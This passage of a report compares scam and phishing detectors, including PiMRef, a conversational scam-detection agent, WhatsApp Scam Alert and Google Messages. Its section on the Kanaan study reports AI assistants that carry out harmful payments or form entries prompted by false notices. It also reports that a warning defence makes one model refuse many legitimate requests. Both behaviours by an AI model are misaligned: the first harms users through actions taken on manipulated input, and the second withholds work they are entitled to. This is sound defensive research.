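The PiMRef paper's abstract gives the system's false-positive rate as 0.81%, but in the results that figure belongs to SpamAssassin. SpamAssassin caught only 2.5% of the phishing in one collection and 8.1% in another, while PiMRef caught 91.2% and 93.1%. In the inboxes, PiMRef's published precision of 90.29% implies about 10 false positives, if it caught all 87 simulated phishing emails and the six real ones. By the same reasoning, ChatSpamDetector flagged about 12% to 13% of the legitimate mail in those inboxes.

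In another test, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 500 legitimate emails in the style of their artificial phishing emails without changing the purpose. PiMRef flagged none of them, while an older detector that relies on features of the text and headers flagged 28.2%.

PiMRef's low false-positive rate depends heavily on its second condition, that the email must include a request for action. When the researchers dropped this condition, the false-positive rate on the 2,103 emails rose from 1.2% to 13.8%, and recall rose by only one percentage point. The system therefore found a mismatch between the claimed identity and the sending domain in about one legitimate email in seven. With the condition in place, most of those emails were not flagged because they didn't include a request for action. A fraud alert does include one, so the condition would not protect Marlow Bank if a contractor sent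 its alerts from another domain.

In the seven older collections, ten addresses from a few large senders caused 216 of the 250 remaining false alarms. Approving each address for only one identity would have removed those 216 without also approving messages from the same address that claimed another identity. However, the researchers chose the ten addresses after seeing the errors, and an approved address becomes dangerous if a fraudster takes it over.

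PiMRef compares the sender with an outside record. This makes it more robust than the domain-matching prompt, which compares the sender with the link and so passes any fraudster who uses one domain for both. PiMRef still can't detect a fraudster who has broken into a bank's real email account, and it doesn't flag emails that claim no identity.

### Following a whole conversation

Many scams begin with an innocent message and bring up money much later, so the earlier messages are evidence too. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (July 2026) describes a system that combines this evidence with sender checks. Its text components all use DeepSeek V3.1.

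When a message from the other person contains a link, phone number or email address, one component extracts it along with any brand the sender claims to represent. A verifier then looks up the brand's official details and compares them with those in the message. A single-message detector uses the findings to label the message. Separately, from the third message onwards, an investigator keeps a running summary of the conversation, including who the other person claims to be and how threatening the exchange has become. A conversation detector reads the summary and the latest messages, and runs more often as the threat level rises. The system flags the conversation if either detector raises an alarm at any point.

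The researchers tested the system on ConScamBench-278, a set of 278 conversations they assembled. Of the 128 scams, 110 were real and ChatGPT wrote the other 18. Of the 150 harmless conversations, 135 came from public collections of dialogue, and the researchers wrote the other 15 to be easily mistaken for scams. The system caught 126 scams (98.4%) and flagged four harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 2.7% with a 95% interval of 1.0% to 6.7%.

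The false alarm rate on look-alikes may be much higher than that average. All four false alarms were wrong-number chats. In one place the paper says they came from the hard negatives, harmless conversations that the researchers deliberately designed to look like scams. If so, the system flagged 4 of the 15 hard negatives, or 27%, and none of the 135 ordinary conversations. With so few examples, the rate on hard negatives could be anywhere from about 11% to 52%. But elsewhere the paper describes the whole harmless set as generic dialogue, and it never gives the 4-in-15 figure.

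The researchers then wrote 76 more harmless conversations, each of which opens like a common scam:

| Harmless conversation | Number | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 10 | 2 |
| Relative asking for help | 9 | 1 |
| Finance and crypto | 9 | 1 |
| Gift card purchase | 10 | 1 |
| Bank fraud alert | 10 | 0 |
| Recruiter | 9 | 0 |
| Marketplace haggling | 10 | 0 |
| Customer support | 9 | 0 |
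| **Total** | **76** | **5 (6.6%)** |

The 95% interval for the total is 2.8% to 14.5%, and invented conversations may be easier or harder to classify than real ones, so the paper is too confident in calling 6.6% "a realistic upper bound" on false alarms in everyday use. Wrong-number messages are the clearest weakness, since they also account for all four earlier errors.

This second test provides no evidence about sender checks, because the researchers left out every link, phone number, email address and impersonated brand, so the verifier had nothing to look up. Its ten bank alerts are quite unlike Marlow Bank's alert, which has a link, a phone number and the bank's name.

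### How much the verifier contributed

The evidence on the verifier comes from the first test, in which the researchers removed one component at a time. They also compared the system with single calls to the same model:

| Version | Harmless conversations flagged (of 150) | Scams caught (of 128) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4 (2.7%) | 126 |
| Without the verifier | 10 (6.7%) | 126 |
| Without the single-message detector | 3 (2.0%) | 126 |
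| One call, last six messages | 0 | 78 |
| One call, whole conversation | 2 (1.3%) | 124 |
| One call, whole conversation, separate comparison | 10 (6.7%) | 121 |

Removing the verifier raised the false-positive rate from 2.7% to 6.7% and left recall unchanged. This is the result we would expect if the check is useful, since it should clear honest senders without also clearing scammers. But the difference is only six conversations, and the paper doesn't identify them or report what the verifier found in them.

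In the third row, with the single-message detector switched off, the system raised one fewer false alarm than the full version and caught just as many scams. Since the verifier's output goes to that detector, the verifier may mostly have prevented false alarms that the detector would otherwise have added. The last two rows both describe one call to the same model with the whole conversation, yet one flagged two harmless conversations and the other flagged ten. If two versions of the same simple method can differ by eight conversations, a difference of six is weak evidence that a particular component made the difference.

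A test on single text messages is closer to a bank alert. The researchers compared their single-message detector with SmishX, the earlier system it was built on, using DeepSeek V3.1 for both. False positives on 605 legitimate texts fell from 2.8% to 1.5%, or from about 17 texts to 9. Recall on 287 phishing texts rose from 91.3% to 100%. The new detector added the verifier but also changed how it extracts contact details, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The researchers had also corrected some labels and added ten phishing texts, but the results were nearly the same on the messages whose labels they had not changed.

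Earlier messages mattered more for catching scams than for avoiding false alarms. A classifier that read only the last six messages never flagged a harmless conversation, but it missed 50 of the 128 scams. It caught 48.2% of 83 real romance scams, which typically ran to hundreds of messages. The full system caught all 83, half of them by the sixth message. That collection contains no harmless conversations, so it can't be used to measure how many honest strangers the system would have flagged by then.

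### Delay, privacy and lookups

Checking a sender can be quick. PiMRef takes about 0.05 seconds per email because it uses small models and a list of official addresses prepared in advance. Adding an organisation to the list takes about seven minutes, as an AI agent has to search the web for its addresses, but this happens only once per organisation and doesn't delay the email. With GPT-4, ChatSpamDetector took 12.5 seconds and cost about 13 cents per email. These figures date from 2024, and newer models are faster and cheaper. Confirmation by phone can take much longer, and a customer with a paused card may not want to wait.

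How much privacy users give up depends on what leaves their device. PiMRef can run as an Outlook plug-in, and in the test with the three researchers no email content left their machines. Al Barwani and colleagues' method sends past emails to a model, which in their experiment ran on another company's servers. The conversational system is designed to let users keep their chats on their own hardware, but in the tests its text model ran on a cloud service, and with 671 billion parameters it is far too large for a phone. The verifier also sends brand names and contact details, though not the conversation, to an outside search company.

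Opening a link to see where it leads is risky. If the message is a scam, the scammer learns from the visit that someone has received it, and a code in the address may identify the recipient. If the message is genuine, an automatic visit could use up a one-time login link.

Lookups also favour large organisations. The first search result for a brand may be Wikipedia or an app store, so the conversational system also checks the information panel that Google shows for well-known companies. A small courier may not have one. PiMRef started with 5,600 organisations that phishers had impersonated, and its agent found enough evidence to list 3,650. In a sample of 100 organisations, 97% of the domains the agent found were correct, and it found 93% of the official ones. A missing domain can cause a false alarm, because an honest email from it will look like an impersonation.

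Honest senders could prevent some of these errors. *PiMRef* advises organisations to send official email from their own domains and to state clearly who they are. If Marlow Bank did this, registered its name for text messages and linked only to its own site, a filter with access to those records could let the bank's alert through and still flag the fraudster's copy.

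## How do products balance false alarms against missed scams?

A company that builds a scam filter has to decide how many false alarms its users will tolerate, and the answer depends on how rare scams are. Suppose a filter checks 10,000 messages, of which 100 are scams, and catches 95 of the scams. Its false alarms come from the other 9,900 messages:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Scams caught | Precision |
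|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 95 | 91% |
| 1% | 99 | 95 | 49% |
| 6.6% | 653 | 95 | 13% |

At 0.1%, users see about one false warning for every ten correct ones. At 6.6%, they see about seven false warnings for every correct one. In general,

*precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))*

where *π* is the share of messages that are scams, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. For at least half the warnings to be correct, *f* can't exceed *rπ/(1 − π)*, which is 0.96% here. If only one message in 1,000 were a scam, the limit would be about 0.1%.

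The 6.6% false alarm rate comes from the 76 conversations written to resemble scams, so it is too high for a whole inbox. Suppose 500 of the 9,900 legitimate messages are look-alikes, and the filter flags 6.6% of those and 0.1% of the rest. False alarms then fall to about 42 and precision rises to 69%. But 33 of the 42 are look-alikes, so about 5% of the legitimate messages would account for more than three quarters of the false alarms.

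### Warning or blocking

If a filter blocks Marlow Bank's genuine alert, the customer may first learn about the paused card when a shop declines it. If it blocks a one-time passcode, the user can't log in. A warning does less damage because the recipient can still read the message. However, if most warnings are wrong, people have good reason to ignore them. At a precision of 13%, for example, 87% of warnings are false alarms. If people ignore the warnings, the filter no longer protects them from the scams it does detect.

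The costs of the two errors determine the best threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a message is a scam, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed scam. Flagging the message is better than leaving it alone when *pM* is greater than *(1 − p)F*, which means when

*p > F / (F + M)*

If an unnecessary warning does a fiftieth as much harm as a missed scam, the filter should warn whenever the probability that a message is a scam is above about 2%. If blocking an honest message does as much harm as missing a scam, the filter should block only when that probability is above 50%.

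This rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate. A classifier that has learned a shortcut breaks that assumption, as in the earlier worked example. The rule also assumes that people act on every warning. A filter that warned at 2% could produce so many false alarms that people stopped acting on its warnings.

### Moving the threshold or removing a shortcut

Suppose a classifier relies on deadlines and links, and gives both texts from Pellow Parcels a score of 0.8. Because the scores are equal, no threshold classifies both texts correctly. A threshold of 0.7 flags the genuine text, and a threshold of 0.9 misses the scam. If retraining makes the deadline count for less and the PIN request for more, the scores might become 0.2 for the genuine text and 0.9 for the scam. A threshold of 0.5 would then classify both correctly.

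A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more scams, while removing a shortcut can reduce both errors. It may not, since the matched negatives in Kale and Vishwanath's experiment also reduced detection in new applications at the default threshold.

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, tested both kinds of change on AI assistants that act for a user. They gave the models false notices and genuine counterparts, each with a request to act on it through simulated tools, such as a payment service or a web form. Carrying out a harmful request is comparable to missing a scam, and failing to carry out a legitimate one to a false alarm.

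One defence was a short warning that messages about urgent deadlines, account verification or fees are often fraudulent. The other was fine-tuning on 249 false notices, which the model learned to refuse, and 249 genuine counterparts, which it learned to act on. The table shows the share of requests carried out before and after each defence:

| Model and defence | Harmful requests | Legitimate requests |
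|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, warning | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, warning | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B, warning | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 77.5% → 27.3% | 97.5% → 96.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuning | 86.8% → 15.5% | 97.5% → 83.9% |

The warning had much the same effect as lowering the threshold for suspicion. Gemini carried out harmful requests 22 percentage points less often, but it also carried out legitimate ones 41 points less often. Fine-tuning gave Llama a far better tradeoff, reducing harmful actions by 50 points and legitimate ones by less than one point.

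The comparison is rough because the researchers tested the warning on notices they had constructed and the fine-tuned models on real attacks. In all these tests, the models had to rate the notice's credibility before they acted. When Kanaan and colleagues left out that step, fine-tuning reduced both types of error for Gemma. Harmful actions fell from 93.6% to 43.8%, and legitimate actions rose from 97.5% to 99.0%. Llama's results without the rating step varied too much between training runs to be reliable. Models trained only on genuine notices carried out 99.5% of the legitimate requests, so Gemma's small gain in legitimate actions probably came from practice with the tools.

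### Scams without the familiar cues

A classifier that treats urgency and bad spelling as signs of fraud will flag honest messages that have them and miss scams that don't. In the same October 2026 study, Kanaan and colleagues tested how much such cues affect a model's judgment. They had GPT-4o rewrite 395 false notices and real attacks to add spelling mistakes, generic greetings, urgent wording and excessive capitals, without changing any claim, link or requested action.

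The five models' average credibility rating for the same fraud was 0.96 points lower on a seven-point scale when the notices included the cues. The ratings were already low, but the change could affect how a filter with a fixed threshold classifies the notices. Qwen3-14B gave the original notices an average of 3.3, just above the researchers' cut-off of 3 for "untrustworthy", and the rewritten ones 1.9.

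The cues reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points, and the models still carried out 64.6% of the requests based on rewritten notices they had rated 1 or 2. A low rating is therefore a poor safeguard unless something stops the assistant from acting. The researchers did not add the cues to genuine notices, a test that would have shown directly whether form alone causes false alarms.

Fraudsters can also use language models to write messages without the usual signs of a scam. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran ten detectors on public datasets for *SoK*, a review of machine-written phishing that they have since revised. They scored each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines false alarms and missed scams into one number, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

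Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on machine-written text than on human-written text. SecureNet, the best on human-written text, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The two kinds of text came from different datasets, so the difference may not be due only to whether a human or a machine wrote the text. The score also includes errors on legitimate machine-written messages, so false alarms could account for part of the drop.

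A more controlled test started from the same 1,600 phishing messages and varied only the rewriting method. One method mostly replaced words with synonyms, and another let a language model rewrite the messages fairly freely.

| Detector | Score, synonyms replaced | Score, free rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |

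Six detectors did worse on the free rewrites and four did better. Chen and colleagues compared the free rewrites that SecureNet and PhishingV3 each missed with those each caught. The missed messages were less likely to contain urgent wording (by about 15 percentage points), references to logins or accounts (36 to 38 points), and requests to submit information (31 to 39 points).

These are associations, and the researchers did not test whether restoring a cue would restore detection. Requests for information can reflect a scam's purpose as well as its form.

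Detection also depended on which language model wrote the scam. With the same prompts and procedure, SecureNet caught 7.4% of the phishing written by DeepSeek, while XGBoost, a detector that uses features of writing style, caught 87.8%. A developer who tests a detector on one model's scams could badly misjudge how well it catches another's.

The benchmark also suggests a new source of false alarms, because a bank that drafts its alerts with a language model may make them more like scams. Chen and colleagues measured combinations of persuasion techniques, such as authority with scarcity. In human-written text, every combination was stronger in phishing than in honest messages. In machine-written text, only two of 21 were clearly stronger in phishing, and 12 were stronger in honest messages. For most combinations, the increase from human to machine writing was larger in honest messages than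 in phishing.

### WhatsApp's Scam Alert

WhatsApp's Scam Alert shows how a company can build a filter without reading its users' messages. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, described the system on 12 August 2026, when a limited beta began. A wider rollout began on 8 December, starting in countries where English is widely spoken (Pogorelec, 2026, *WhatsApp rolls out Scam Alerts to flag scam-like messages from non-contacts*). The feature is off by default.

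The app then downloads a small model that runs on the phone and scores incoming messages from people who aren't in the user's contacts. Meta trained it on patterns in scam conversations that users had reported, and says it scores messages by their language and the structure of the conversation. The model could have learned the shortcuts described earlier, but Meta publishes no test that would show whether it has.

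User reports are useful training data because they come from real chats. However, people report the scams they recognise, so the most convincing ones are probably underrepresented. People also report honest messages, as in the British data. Meta does not describe where its legitimate training examples came from.

When the model flags a message, WhatsApp pauses the chat and tells the recipient where the sender is messaging from and which groups the two share. The sender doesn't see the warning. According to *Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning* (Starks, 2026), the warning includes the words "found common scam patterns in this chat". Those words would accurately describe Marlow Bank's genuine alert, and Pogorelec notes that legitimate messages can trigger the warning.

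The recipient can block or report the sender, continue the conversation, or mark the chat as trusted. Marking it as trusted removes the warning and stops Scam Alert from flagging that chat again. This prevents repeated warnings about an honest recruiter, but it also helps a scammer who wins the recipient's trust before asking for money.

A user who trusts a chat can also send WhatsApp the last five messages received in it. If the sender is honest, these are ideal hard negatives: real, legitimate messages that the current model mistook for scams. But a scammer may have fooled the user, in which case the messages are scams labeled as legitimate.

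### Checking only strangers

Skipping messages from contacts avoids many false alarms. Suppose that, of the 10,000 messages, 8,000 of the legitimate ones came from contacts and five of the scams came from contacts' hijacked accounts. A filter that checks only messages from strangers would then check 1,900 legitimate messages and 95 scams. With the same 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches 90 scams and raises 19 false alarms, so its precision is 83% instead of 49%.

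But honest strangers include banks, couriers and recruiters, whose messages are the most likely to look like scams. If the false-positive rate among strangers were 5%, the filter would raise 95 false alarms and precision would return to 49%.

The filter also misses every scam sent from a contact's account. Malwarebytes' *WhatsApp is testing a new warning for scam messages* (2026) gives the example of a "vote for my friend" message that fraudsters send from accounts they have taken over. The filter treats a daughter with a new phone as a stranger, so her legitimate messages can trigger a false alarm.

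### What the "trust" button measures

Because Meta can't read the chats to check whether the warnings were correct, each phone counts how many warnings it showed and how many times the user chose each response. A protected computing system adds up the counts from many phones, leaves out small groups and adds random noise, so that Meta receives only approximate totals. Meta calls the counts of user responses essential for measuring the false-positive rate.

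The totals alone can't give the false-positive rate, because they don't include the number of legitimate chats that the model checked and didn't flag. If users correctly marked 40 flagged chats as trusted, the rate would be 4% if the model had checked 1,000 legitimate chats and 0.04% if it had checked 100,000. The totals are closer to a measure of precision.

Even as a measure of precision they are imperfect, because users make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 warnings appear, 600 of them on scams:

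| | Blocked or reported | Trusted | No action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 400 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| Legitimate chats | 150 | 150 | 100 | 400 |
| **What the company sees** | **550** | **250** | **200** | **1,000** |

Users acted on 800 chats and pressed "trust" on 250 of them, which suggests that 31% of the warnings were false. The true figure is 40%, so this estimate is too low. It could instead be too high, for example if scammers persuaded more of their victims to press "trust".

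In an experiment by Timko and colleagues, participants often mistook genuine texts for fakes, even without a warning. A banner that says a chat may be a scam probably makes people more likely to block an honest sender, and the system would then count its false alarm as a success. The totals also omit missed scams, because these produce no warning.

The counts are more useful for comparing versions of the model. Meta tests versions by having each phone randomly assign itself to a group. If users trust 30% of the flagged chats with one version and 20% with another, a smaller share of the second version's flags were probably false alarms. But the second version might instead have flagged honest messages that looked more like scams, so more people blocked them.

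Outsiders could measure the error rate more directly. Meta says it publishes the model's weights, and it records a digital fingerprint of every version in a public log, so researchers can check that their copy is the one WhatsApp uses. Someone with a collection of genuine bank alerts could run them through the model and publish the share it wrongly flags. A fraudster could use the same access to rewrite a message until the model no longer flagged it. Meta plans to reward researchers who find systematic ways to evade detection.

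### Scam Detection in Google Messages

Google began offering a similar feature in its Messages app in early 2025. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, the feature looks for suspicious patterns as a conversation develops, because many scams begin innocently. It differs from Scam Alert mainly in being on by default.

| | WhatsApp Scam Alert | Google Messages Scam Detection |
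|---|---|---|
| Default setting | Off | On |
| Messages checked | From non-contacts | From non-contacts |
| Where the model runs | On the phone | On the phone, with optional cloud analysis since October 2026 |
| Response to a likely scam | Pauses the chat and warns | Warns |
| If the user disagrees | Mark the chat as trusted | Dismiss the warning |
| Error rate in the company's description | None | None |

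Turning scam detection on by default protects people who would never look for the feature, but it also exposes them to false alarms from something they did not choose. Scam Alert's users all chose to turn it on, so they may be warier than average, and their responses may not predict other people's.

Google says its research and a survey of beta users found that such alerts helped people be more cautious on the phone. It also cites a smartphone comparison it paid for, which rated Android highest for fraud protection. Neither result is an error rate, and more cautious people could also be ignoring honest callers.

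Neither company's description gives a false-positive rate, precision or recall, so readers cannot tell which row of the first table is closest to either product, or which product raises fewer false alarms.

### A second check, or no verdict

A product can send flagged messages to a slower, more accurate check before it warns anyone. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are scams, and the first filter has 95% recall and a 6.6% false-positive rate. It flags 748 messages, 95 of them scams. If the second check confirms 95% of those scams and clears 90% of the flagged legitimate messages, users see 90 correct warnings and 65 false ones. Precision rises from 13% to 58%, recall falls from 95% to 90%, and the slower check handles less than 8% of the messages.

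This benefit depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If both rely on the message's form, the second might clear only 20% of the honest messages, which would leave 523 false alarms. New information, such as a verified sender, is more likely to help. In the conversational system described earlier, false alarms were lower with the verifier than without it. A second check can't recover a scam that the first one missed, so the first check needs a low threshold for flagging messages.

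Some products already use parts of this design. Messenger has a two-stage check that starts by flagging chats with new contacts if they show common scam patterns, such as suspicious job offers (Meta, 2026). Google announced an optional Enhanced Protection mode for Messages in October 2026. According to *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features* (Simons, 2026), the mode adds cloud analysis to Scam Detection and warns users about links from unfamiliar numbers. Cloud analysis can use a larger model than a phone can run, but message data has to leave the phone. The link warnings may also appear on legitimate messages from couriers and banks, because many customers have not saved their numbers.

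Products can also abstain by giving the user information without a verdict. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp now pauses before you message unknown numbers* describes a screen that shows the country of a stranger's phone number and any shared groups before the user opens a chat. This avoids labeling honest senders as scammers, but users can't tell from the screen which strangers to suspect, because it appears for all of them.

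A filter could instead abstain only when the text isn't enough to tell whether a message is a scam. For Marlow Bank's alert, it could display a notice that the sender can't be confirmed and suggest calling the number on the back of the card. A customer with the genuine alert would lose a few minutes, and one with the fraudster's copy would learn that the bank hadn't sent it.
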